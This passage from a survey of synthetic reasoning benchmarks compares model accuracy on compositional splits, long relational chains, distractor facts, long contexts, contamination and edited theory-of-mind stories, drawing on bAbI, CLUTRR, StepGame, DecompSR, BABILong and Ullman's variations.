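*D* = 1 − Σ_*k* *p_k*^α *q_k*^(1−α),

where *p_k* and *q_k* are the shares of element *k* in the training and test sets. *D* is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often.

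On CFQ, a set of generated questions about films and companies, a transformer scored 98.5% with a random split and 17.9% with the split whose training and test questions differed most in how they combined basic elements. On SCAN, where models translate commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into actions, the scores were 100% and 1.1%.

The automatic method covers many kinds of combination at once, but Tamari and colleagues preferred manual control because it let them know which combinations a model had seen, and therefore what a failure might mean.

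### Four kinds of data

Dyna-bAbI has three training sets and one test set for its main experiment, which covers seven bAbI tasks (1, 2, 3, 5, 11, 12 and 13):

| Name | Contents | Questions | Supporting facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *concat* | The original training data for all seven tasks | 63,000 | 1.68 |
| *inject* | The same stories, plus every possible question about where a person or object is | 190,158 | 1.42 |
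| *diverse* | New stories, with about equal numbers of questions for each number of supporting facts | 17,000 | 2.17 |
| *mix* | Test stories that can combine anything from the seven tasks | 3,000 | 2.50 |

The generator makes the *diverse* and *mix* sets by rejection sampling, as in ToMi, because most questions about random stories would need only one or two facts. The *diverse* stories still omit some combinations that the test includes. For example, pronouns in these stories occur only with movement, never when someone picks up, drops or hands over an object.

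A smaller version of the experiment uses only tasks 2 and 11. A larger one uses twelve tasks, adding yes/no questions, counting, lists, negation and uncertainty.

### What happened to the near-perfect scores

The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on *concat*. STM is a memory-based network that had the best published results on bAbI at the time. BiDAF and RoBERTa can only copy answers from the story, so they could not be evaluated on the twelve-task test.

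| Test | Entity network | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, original | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Two tasks, *mix* | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seven tasks, original | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Seven tasks, *mix* | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| Twelve tasks, original | 96.2 | 99.3 | | | 99.5 |
| Twelve tasks, *mix* | 32.0 | 35.7 | | | 67.4 |

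The original tests hardly distinguish these models, but *mix* does. The two networks designed for bAbI did worst on it, and the two pretrained transformers did best. On two tasks, T5 and BiDAF handled pronouns and objects together almost perfectly, so they cannot have relied on the shortcut that ignores pronouns, though the entity network and STM may have.

T5's 62.7% is uncertain because the same cell has 49.6% in the version that Tamari and colleagues published in 2022. Each figure matches the error breakdown in its own version, so neither looks like a typo, and they may come from different training runs.

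The researchers then trained T5 on the two enriched datasets and tested it on *mix* again:

| Training data | One fact | Two facts | Three or more | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, *inject* | 89.8 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| Seven tasks, *diverse* | 100 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Twelve tasks, *inject* | 92.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| Twelve tasks, *diverse* | 99.0 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

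On seven tasks, tripling the number of questions raised accuracy from 62.7% to 71.6%, while a set of 17,000 more varied examples raised it to 95.8%. Tamari and colleagues call the first gain marginal, which is fair for 9 points, but the gain was 22 points if the starting accuracy was really 49.6%. Either way, the varied data worked much better with less than a tenth as many questions.

On twelve tasks, varied training left more errors. Accuracy was 84.8% overall and 81.2% on questions with three or more supporting facts, but fell below 70% for some complex combinations. It stayed high on counting and list questions, perhaps because the stories always state explicitly when an object changes hands.

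### The same question in two forms

If a model knows that Bill is in the bathroom, it should be able to answer both "Where is Bill?" and "Is Bill in the bathroom?" Tamari and colleagues took 446 yes/no questions from the twelve-task *mix* test whose correct answer was "yes", rewrote each as a "where is" question, and gave both forms to the T5 model trained on *diverse*:

| | "Where is" correct | "Where is" wrong |
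|---|---|---|
| Yes/no correct | 209 | 4 |
| Yes/no wrong | 145 | 88 |

T5 got 79% right in the "where is" form but only 48% in the yes/no form. In 145 cases it named the right place but did not confirm that the person was there.

In one of these stories, Jeff drops an apple in the bathroom. Later, Bill is in either the kitchen or the bathroom, and then he picks up the apple, so he must be in the bathroom. T5 answered "bathroom" to the first form and "maybe" to the second.

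In training, the usual answer is "maybe" when a story gives two possible places for someone and the question asks about one of them. A model could learn to answer "maybe" whenever it sees a sentence giving two possible places, without checking whether another event shows where the person is. This shortcut would explain T5's worst result. Some stories give two possible places for each of two people and imply that the two are together, so they must be in the one place given for both. T5's accuracy on yes/no questions about these stories was close to zero, well below guessing.

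Every correct answer in the comparison was "yes", so a model biased against answering "yes" would produce a similar table. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" or "maybe" would show whether T5 has this bias.

### Does failure reveal a shortcut?

The drop from 99.8% to 62.7% shows that T5 did not learn a procedure that works for every valid story. It may have learned shortcuts, or it may have learned procedures that were sound for the training tasks but incomplete for the test.

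Questions about giving illustrate the second possibility. If Jeff is in the garden and hands Daniel the milk, Daniel must be in the garden too. Among the seven original tasks, only task 5 includes giving, and its questions are about who gave what to whom, never where anyone is, so they don't train a model to infer that giver and receiver are in the same place. In the *mix* test, 567 questions depend on an act of giving. T5 correctly answered 12% of those with two supporting facts and 30% of those with three, compared with 72% and 54% of all questions with two and three supporting facts. The lower accuracy looks more like the result of a gap in the training data than of a shortcut.

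Tamari and colleagues tested whether the new questions were simply too hard for T5 by training the model further on stories like those in the test. With 500 extra examples per question type, accuracy passed 90% on both the seven-task and twelve-task tests, so T5 can learn to answer most of these questions. But this training makes the test in-distribution again, so some of that accuracy may come from new shortcuts. The result also doesn't show that the original data contained enough information to learn the answers.

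*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) argues that a generalization test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalization. By that standard, the questions about giving are hard to defend as fair for models trained on *concat*. But standard neural models also failed on artificial datasets that Geiger et al. built to be provably fair, so poor training coverage cannot explain every failure of this kind.

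With *diverse*, T5 reached 95.8% without any change to its design, which suggests that coverage explains much of the drop on seven tasks. Variety may not explain the whole gain, though. The *diverse* stories average 20 sentences, the same as the *mix* stories, and their questions need nearly as many facts. They also include questions about where people are after one person gives another something. The *inject* set has such questions too, so they alone cannot explain why it led to a lower score than *diverse*, but practice with longer chains of facts might.

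In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) separated variety from quantity more carefully. They used COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat", but in the test they appear as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

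A small transformer scored 2.1% on these test sentences. Adding 60% more training sentences of the same kinds left it at 1.7%. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase step by step, but never the tested combination:

| Training data, each row including the ones above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, enlarged | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects and objects | 16.8% |
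| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, like "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The standard deviation of scores between training runs was as high as 18 points, but the overall trend is clear. Verb tenses, which add no new noun phrases, made little difference. Moisio and colleagues conclude that seeing many kinds of noun phrase in both positions teaches a model that noun phrases are interchangeable. A score near zero on a compositional split can therefore reflect narrow training data rather than a fixed limit of the model.

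The same study raises a problem for the automatic method. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the difference in compounds between training and test grows, and they took this difference to capture the core difficulty. But when Moisio and colleagues made the training data for SCAN more varied and kept the test fixed, both the difference in compounds and accuracy increased.

Poor coverage and shortcuts are also partly the same explanation, because many wrong rules fit narrow training data as well as the right one, and more of those rules fail when the data are varied. The "maybe" answers are better evidence of a particular shortcut than the overall drop. Editing only the sentence that gives two possible places would test for that shortcut directly.

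### New combinations with old answers

Success on a compositional split can be misleading too. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to process strings of letters with sequences of simple operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most common letter. The test used the same operations in new sequences.

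Some of those test sequences were equivalent to sequences in the training set. For example, finding the most common letter and then keeping vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then finding the most common one, if the most common letter is a vowel. A model that has learned the first sequence as a single function can answer the second without combining separate skills. Pruthi and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of test sequences that are equivalent to at least one training sequence. When they removed the overlap, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero.

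They also varied how often each operation appeared in each position, and next to every other operation, in the training and test sets. The more these patterns differed between the two sets, the worse the models did, even when training included the intermediate results.

Story benchmarks can have the same problem if a simple rule, such as naming the last place mentioned, also works on the new combinations. T5's 98.1% on the two-task *mix* test is consistent with the model making the intended inference, but comparing that score with those of simple rules on the same stories would provide stronger evidence.

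### Do the new tests rank models like other benchmarks?

A harder benchmark is not necessarily a more useful one. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* proposes a measure called *concurrence*, which is high when two benchmarks rank a set of models alike:

concurrence(*B*₁, *B*₂) = corr(*P*₁, *P*₂),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the models' scores on the two benchmarks. The study used 20 kinds of model and two correlations. Pearson's *r* measures how close the relation between the scores is to a straight line. Kendall's τ measures how often two models come in the same order on both benchmarks, and the study treats a τ above 0.8 as high.

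Tamari and colleagues compared bAbI with SQuAD, the human-written reading test:

| Compared with SQuAD | *r* | τ |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 2 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Seven-task *mix* | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Scores on Task 2 have almost no correlation with scores on SQuAD because 16 of the 20 models tie at 100% on Task 2. On *mix*, scores range from 31% to 80%.

Part of the 0.92 correlation arises because pretrained models do better than the others on both tests. Calculated from the published scores, *r* is about 0.75 among the ten pretrained models and 0.48 among the nine others with a *mix* score. The two tests' rankings are therefore less similar within each group than across all the models.

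High concurrence also does not show that a benchmark requires inference. The study that proposed the measure built a benchmark from passages of 150 random words. Each question was a garbled copy of the words around the answer, so approximate word matching was enough to answer it. This benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD among models without pretraining. A model's rank on *mix* may likewise depend on word matching as well as on keeping track of a story.

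Results from different compositional tests do not always agree either. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports concurrence values near zero for many pairs of tests. The value was 0.02 for two splits of SCAN, one made by the automatic method and the other based on the command "turn left".

### Newer models

Among models trained only on the original bAbI data, the best published result on the seven-task *mix* test seems to be 80.0%, from the largest version of ALBERT, another pretrained transformer. Tamari later trained models with additional labels for what is true after each sentence of a story. According to the thesis *What's my model inside of?*, this brought only marginal gains on the compositional tests.

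There seem to be no published scores for current large language models on the *mix* tests. A high score would be harder to interpret, because nobody outside the companies that train these models can check which combinations were in the training data. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the COGS sentences described above. The ordinary text used to train those models already contained phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects, so the combination was not new.

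Pruthi and colleagues found a related effect in Llama 3-8B, an open language model, on a test where models predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy on new combinations of operations improved significantly when the extra training data included other combinations that did the same thing. They recommend that benchmark designers call a combination new only if its overall result differs from that of every combination in the training data.

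## Longer chains, irrelevant facts and longer texts

Besides producing new combinations of skills, a generator can keep the skills and the rules of inference the same and make the stories harder in other ways. Each way should defeat a different kind of shortcut:

| Change to the test stories | Shortcut that should fail | Rule that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| More steps from facts to answer | Memorizing the answer to each short combination of facts | Any sound rule that the model can repeat often enough |
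| More distractors | Using every fact in the story | Following only the links between the people or objects in the question |
| More text around the facts | Relying on a fact's exact position, such as the last sentence before the question | Looking for sentences in the generator's style |

### Family stories with a missing relation

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, built a benchmark of short stories about families. A model has to name the relation between two people when the story does not state it. The generator has four steps:

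1. Create a random family from marriages and parent–child links, then apply kinship rules to work out all the other relations.
2. Pick one relation as the answer.
3. Replace it with two relations that imply it, then replace one of those in the same way, and so on until the chain is long enough.
4. Turn the chain into a story, using sentences written by crowd workers.

Suppose the answer is that Jim is Brett's grandson. The generator can replace this with "Boyd is Brett's son" and "Jim is Boyd's son". It can then replace Boyd's relation to Brett with "Frank is Brett's son" and "Boyd is Frank's brother". In the finished story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and calls his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. To answer, a model has to reverse the process:

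| Facts combined | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Frank is Brett's son, Boyd is Frank's brother | Boyd is Brett's son |
| Boyd is Brett's son, Jim is Boyd's son | Jim is Brett's grandson |

Boyd could be Frank's half-brother, but CLUTRR's rules ignore such cases.

The model receives the two names instead of a written question, so the wording cannot reveal the answer. The names come at random from a list of 300. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example they tried, in chains of two to six facts. Crowd workers under time pressure got 40% to 50% right when a chain had more than three facts.

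In the main test, Sinha and colleagues trained networks on chains of two and three facts and tested them on chains of up to ten. CLUTRR has 58 two-fact combinations and 236 three-fact ones. A network could memorize nearly all of these, but that would not be enough to solve a chain of seven. The researchers also held back some three-fact combinations and a fifth of the crowd workers' sentences for the test.

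One study compared networks that read the stories with a graph network that received the family relations directly. The graph network was almost perfect on new combinations of three facts, and the best text model was much less accurate. All the models got worse as the chains grew. When the test reused sentences from training, the text models did about as well as the graph network, so their main difficulty was reading unfamiliar wording.

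### Three kinds of added facts

CLUTRR can add three kinds of facts that are not needed for the answer:

- *Irrelevant* facts branch off from one of the two people in question, such as "Ann is Brett's sister".
- *Supporting* facts offer a detour between people in the chain, such as "Carol is Brett's wife" and "Boyd is Carol's son".
- *Disconnected* facts concern nobody in the chain.

"Supporting" has a different meaning here than in bAbI, where a supporting fact is necessary. The table shows percentage accuracy for networks that trained on stories without added facts:

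| Added facts in the test | LSTM with attention | BERT with an LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 67 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 70 | 55 | 51 |
| Supporting | 76 | 66 | 24 |
| Disconnected | 49 | 50 | 80 |

The graph network's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% when the test added a second route to the same answer. All its training graphs were single chains, and it had evidently learned a method that works only on those. After training on stories with added facts, it scored 93% to 98% on stories of the same kind, so it could learn the task.

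The LSTM did better with irrelevant and supporting facts than without them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences contain cues, such as whether a person is male or female, which narrows down the possible relations.

### Language models on family chains

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, had language models write out their reasoning on CLUTRR stories. They also checked each written step against a table of kinship rules, corrected the wrong ones and let the model continue from there. Scores are percentages:

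| Facts in the chain | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, corrected | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89 | 93 | 87 | 90 |
| 4–5 | 78 | 85 | 74 | 80 |
| 6–7 | 68 | 80 | 65 | 73 |
| 8–10 | 60 | 75 | 57 | 71 |

About three-quarters of the errors found in both models' steps were failures to reverse a relation. For example, if a story says that Mildred is Gerald's daughter, the model may need to infer that Gerald is Mildred's father. Only 16% of GPT-5.4's errors and 4% of Claude's came from combining two relations wrongly. This looks more like careless use of a sound procedure than a shortcut. The written steps might not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but correcting them raised accuracy, so they must have had some influence on the answers.

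Even with corrections, the models missed a quarter or more of the longest chains. Part of the reason may be the stories. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) found wrong and incomplete answers in the datasets they used, which included CLUTRR. GPT-5 scored 73.2% on CLUTRR by itself and 72.3% when it only extracted the relations and a logic program chained them. Chaining was therefore probably not what limited GPT-5's score.

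A result in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) also suggests that reading the relations is harder than reasoning over them. The system solved every CLUTRR story with five to ten relations when it was given the family graph, but scored 66.6% on one version of the test when a 7-billion-parameter language model had to read the relations from the text.

### StepGame and its wrong sentences

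*StepGame* (2022) applies the same idea to positions. For example, if A is to the left of B and B is above C, then A is to the upper left of C. The benchmark uses eight directions and an adjustable number of steps. It was a response to bAbI's position tasks, which have little variety in wording and which, according to earlier work, a model can solve in a single step.

Crowd workers wrote StepGame's sentence templates, and *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 14 of the 214 templates do not match the direction they are meant to express. Four of these errors can be removed from the existing stories only by deleting the sentences, in some cases because one template stood for several directions.

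Such errors matter more for long chains. If all templates are equally common, about 18% of three-step stories and 49% of ten-step stories contain at least one wrong sentence in the chain. Not every wrong sentence changes the answer, but even a model that reasoned perfectly would be less accurate on longer chains.

GPT-5 scored 89.1% on three-step stories and 81.4% on ten-step stories in tests by Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues. When a logic program did the chaining instead, the scores were 89.2% and 87.8%. GPT-5's own chaining therefore seems to have lowered its ten-step score by only about six points, and its other errors probably came from misread or faulty sentences.

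### Changing one factor at a time

McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *DecompSR*, rebuilt this kind of test to vary each factor separately. Their generator takes a random walk on a grid and writes one sentence for each step. The walk never visits the same point twice, because a loop would let a model reach the answer in fewer steps. A logic program confirmed that every story leads to the labelled answer.

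The table shows percentage accuracy for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

| Steps | Sentences in order | In order, with distractors | Shuffled, no distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 83 | 76 | 74 |
| 10 | 80 | 73 | 65 |
| 20 | 77 | 61 | 48 |
| 50 | 69 | 39 | 16 |
| 100 | 39 | 20 | 7 |

Length alone lowered accuracy only slightly up to 50 steps. When the sentences are in order, a model can update one position as it reads. When they are shuffled, it has to search for the next link at each step, and this lowered accuracy more than distractors did. A rule that adds up every movement in the story fails when there are distractors, but o4-mini lost only seven points to them at ten steps, so it can't have relied on that rule.

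The 7% at the bottom right is below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. McPheat and colleagues found that reasoning models begin to give no answer on long chains, often with the explanation that the story doesn't contain enough information.

Wording had mixed effects. Replacing the objects' labels with people's names or nonsense words made little difference. Translating the stories into Hindi cost o4-mini about four points at both one and ten steps. Replacing the direction words with nonsense words, which the model had to learn from five examples, cost much more:

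| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense directions | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models cannot apply new words systematically, but the examples in their prompt contain mistakes. The word "voure" means "right" in several sentences, yet in one it translates "at the 6:00 position", which means "below". Another sentence translates "over" with the words for "below" and "left". A model that learned the words carefully would have met these contradictions, so the drop in performance is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

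### bAbI facts inside books

Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, scattered the sentences of bAbI stories through the text of books, keeping them in their original order. The total length can reach millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The table shows how language models did on the first three bAbI tasks without training on them:

| Facts needed | Median accuracy with no book text | Models with at least 85%, no book text | Longest text with at least 85% |
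|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23 of 34 | 64,000 tokens |
| Two | 64% | GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | None |
| Three | 38% | None | None |

The number of facts affected accuracy even before any text was added. With one fact, most models stayed above 85% accuracy only up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 did so up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen-2.5 model did so up to 64,000.

Kuratov and colleagues also put all the facts in one part of the text, and GPT-4-Turbo did worst when that part was in the middle.

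Another method used a search program to pick out the sentences most similar to the question and pass them to a language model. This reached about 60% with one fact but did worse than guessing with two or three. Like the N-gram classifier on task 2, it can find the sentence about who took the milk but miss the one about where that person went. It also didn't preserve the order of the sentences.

Small networks trained on the tasks did much better, and some with fewer than 140 million parameters kept high accuracy on texts of millions of tokens. But bAbI's tiny vocabulary makes its sentences easy to tell apart from a novel, as Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge. A trained network can learn to ignore the novel, and then all the original bAbI shortcuts work. With the added text, rules that depend on exact positions fail, but a rule like "name the last place Mary went" still works.

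One of their training experiments is consistent with this concern. After training on one-fact questions, the language model Mistral-7B scored over 90% on them at every length tested but got worse on the next four tasks. It may have learned to give a person's latest location regardless of the question, though general damage from the training could also explain the decline.

The strongest models of 2026 seem to have no published BABILong scores. The closest recent evidence is *Oolong* (2025), whose questions require combining information from many parts of a text. On its synthetic texts, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91% at 8,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000, and GPT-5 fell from 86% to 46%. Longer texts in this test can also contain more information to combine, so the drop is not due to irrelevant text alone.

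### Running out of memory or compute

A model that fails on long chains may have learned a shortcut for short ones. Or it may have learned the right procedure but lack the memory or computation to complete it, just as someone who knows how to multiply may fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

The clearest evidence for limited computation comes from running the same model on the same stories with different amounts of reasoning. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues did this with GPT-5:

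| Setting | StepGame, ten steps | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Minimal reasoning, prompted with worked examples | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| Medium reasoning | 81.4% | 73.2% |

GPT-5 must have known most of the relevant rules in all three settings. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found a similar limit in three newer models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. The models chained up to three facts from the prompt with at least 94% accuracy, despite 16 decoy chains with the same relations. With six facts, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance.

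Some of the limits found in the DecompSR experiments come from the test setup. GPT-4o answered in about six tokens, too few to write out ten steps of reasoning. McPheat and colleagues capped Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output at 512 tokens, whereas o4-mini used an average of 594 on two-step questions. This cap may partly explain why Claude's score fell from 98% at one step to 20% at ten.

The amount that o4-mini wrote is informative as well. On shuffled stories, its output grew from 122 tokens at one step to 3,250 at 20 steps, then stopped growing:

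| Steps | Average output in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 99% |
| 10 | 2,277 | 52% |
| 20 | 3,250 | 36% |
| 50 | 3,418 | 17% |
| 100 | 3,068 | 7% |

A model that worked through every link should have written far more for 100 steps than for 20. This model apparently stopped partway through the chain or guessed.

Limited computation does not rule out shortcuts, because a model that cannot finish a chain may fall back on one. Wrong answers can help distinguish a shortcut the models share from guessing. McPheat and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same one-step questions, but on longer chains this overlap disappeared and the models rarely gave the same wrong answer. Such a shortcut would have made them agree, but each model could still have had its own. The best test would therefore be to edit a cue in long stories and run the same model with little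 and with much reasoning.

A sudden collapse in scores may come from incomplete or blocked answers rather than weak reasoning. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 on questions about grandsons in families of 20 people and 0 in families of 40. Guessing would probably have produced some correct answers, so many of the model's answers may have been incomplete or unusable. In the BABILong tests, Gemini's safety filter blocked up to 14% of requests as the texts grew longer.

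### Public test items

Language models may also score highly because they were trained on benchmark data, since the bAbI stories have been public since 2015 and CLUTRR since 2019. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem, known as *contamination*. In the first, the training data contain the test items or near copies, so the model can recall the answers. In the second, the data contain the benchmark's training examples, so the model has been trained on that type of question even if every test item is new.

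Contamination is common in language model benchmarks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey that found contamination levels of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. It also cites Li and Flanigan (2024), who found that models do surprisingly well on datasets released before the models' training data were collected.

Generating bAbI and BABILong stories with a program prevents leaked test items only when the stories are new, although Kuratov and colleagues describe both benchmarks as immune for this reason. The released stories are public files, and even new stories from the old generator have the same templates, names and regularities.

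Several studies have found sharp drops on altered versions of popular reasoning benchmarks, according to *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). Such drops suggest memorization, although an altered question may also be harder. A rough comparison is possible for spatial stories, because DecompSR was new when GPT-4o took the test and StepGame had been public for two years. GPT-4o had no worked examples in either case:

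| Steps | StepGame (public) | DecompSR (newly generated) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.6% | 32% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 17% |

Contamination could explain part of this gap. But the two studies used different GPT-4o versions, prompts and scoring, and loops may make some StepGame chains shorter than they look. A fair test would run one model with one prompt on old and new stories from the same generator with the same settings.

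Recall cannot explain all of the success, because models also do well on new items. On newly generated DecompSR stories, o4-mini got 80% of ten-step questions right when the sentences were in order, and GPT-5 made no mistakes on the new SimpleLogic problems of Roy and colleagues. Neither result rules out training on similar questions. Contamination is also a poor explanation for failures on long chains, since recalled answers would raise those scores. If some of the CLUTRR stories were in GPT-5.4's training data, its 60% on the longest chains would overstate its ability to solve new ones.

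## Language models prompted with and trained on generated stories

Contamination is a particular worry with psychologists' false-belief tests, because language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of them. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether models that pass such tests infer what a character believes or just recognize a familiar plot. The same question has come up in later studies that trained models on thousands of generated stories.

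### High scores and small edits

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 two kinds of story. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". In the other, which follows the Sally-Anne plot, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 98% to John thinking that the cat is in the basket. Kosinski concluded that the model did about as well as nine-year-old children.

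All of Kosinski's original stories involved a false belief. A model could therefore answer the belief questions correctly just by naming the contents written on the label or the object's first location.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, edited the stories so that these rules would fail:

| Edit | Wrong belief | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
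|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her that it contains popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | first container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | first container | 97% |
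| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first container | 99% |

In the last edit, GPT-3.5 attributed John's belief to Mark, much as Le and colleagues' rule program confuses Ava with Isla. It gave a lower probability, only 54%, to Mark looking in the basket.

Irrelevant details also affected the answers. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn as the completion of "She loves eating". Ullman had first reported the opposite, and traced the difference to an accidental extra space between two sentences.

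Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a program multiplies small numbers correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized its answers.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned the edits into a dataset averaging about 15 stories per version of the moved-object test. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories but 0% on both those with see-through containers and those with objects placed on top. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on these two edits. Like some of the networks tested on ToMi, GPT-4 must have systematically chosen the wrong place.

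Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow heuristics. They suggest that the models may have acquired these heuristics because people rarely write stories in which someone's belief is simply true, and because models trained to be helpful may treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read.

### Whether the edits add a separate difficulty

Two years later, Ullman co-wrote a more cautious assessment, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). The paper points out that an edited story can be harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a model also has to know that people can see what is inside such a bag and apply this to Sam. The paper cites an experiment by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which people also did worse on edited stories, though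 the models did much worse than the people.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by spelling out one missing step at a time. It used 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers and collected 20 answers per story for each wording. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
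| Adds that anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Adds that she looks at it after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| Adds that she looks and recognizes what the label says | | 27% |
| Adds that she looks and visualizes what is inside | | 56% |
| Adds that she looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so the word itself was probably not the problem. GPT-4 succeeded only when the story said that the character recognized the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model goes beyond pattern matching but lacks some common-sense inferences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that these inferences are missing because a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

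The last wording nearly states the answer, because someone who recognizes ice cream in a container believes that it contains ice cream. GPT-4 scored 90% with this wording, so it could ignore the label when the story stated what the character knew. But inferring what people know from what they can see is a large part of what these tests are meant to measure, and GPT-4 did not do this reliably.

Newer models do much better. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), the improvement since 2023 comes mainly from models becoming more capable overall and partly from training in written reasoning. The only complete failures were on the stories with see-through containers and those with the cat on top. In one case, the summary of a Claude model's reasoning described an edited story as a classic false-belief task, so the model may have overlooked the edit.

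These two edits are also the least clear, because both stories still say that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". A reader could take this to mean that he hasn't noticed the cat's new location. Deleting the sentence would show whether it causes the failures.

Success on the other edits is hard to interpret too, because Ullman's stories have been public since February 2023. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers train a model on its published failures without changing how it works. They recommend testing open models that nobody updates between tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes frontier models' performance as brittle under simple changes to the test format.

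### Training on answers or on written reasoning

Researchers can also train models on generated stories, usually by one of two methods. *Supervised fine-tuning*, as used in the studies below, trains a model to give the correct answer directly. In *reinforcement learning*, the model usually writes out its reasoning before answering and receives a reward if the final answer is correct, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

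Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training set contained 2,000 questions from the Hi-ToM generator, with up to three nested beliefs, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. The table shows percentage accuracy for the smallest model and the standard 7-billion-parameter one:

| Model and training | Fourth-order questions | Hi-ToM | ToMi | ExploreToM | ExploreToM in natural prose |
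|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, untrained | 24 | 30 | 29 | 61 | 55 |
| 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 86 | 71 | 54 | 93 | 73 |
| 0.5B, answers only | 88 | 81 | 78 | 90 | 70 |
| 7B, untrained | 29 | 52 | 55 | 59 | 45 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83 | 83 | 74 | 92 | 75 |
| 7B, answers only | 94 | 87 | 81 | 96 | 78 |

Across all five models and five tests, training on answers alone gave the higher score in 18 of 25 comparisons. But it also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, which reinforcement learning did not do.

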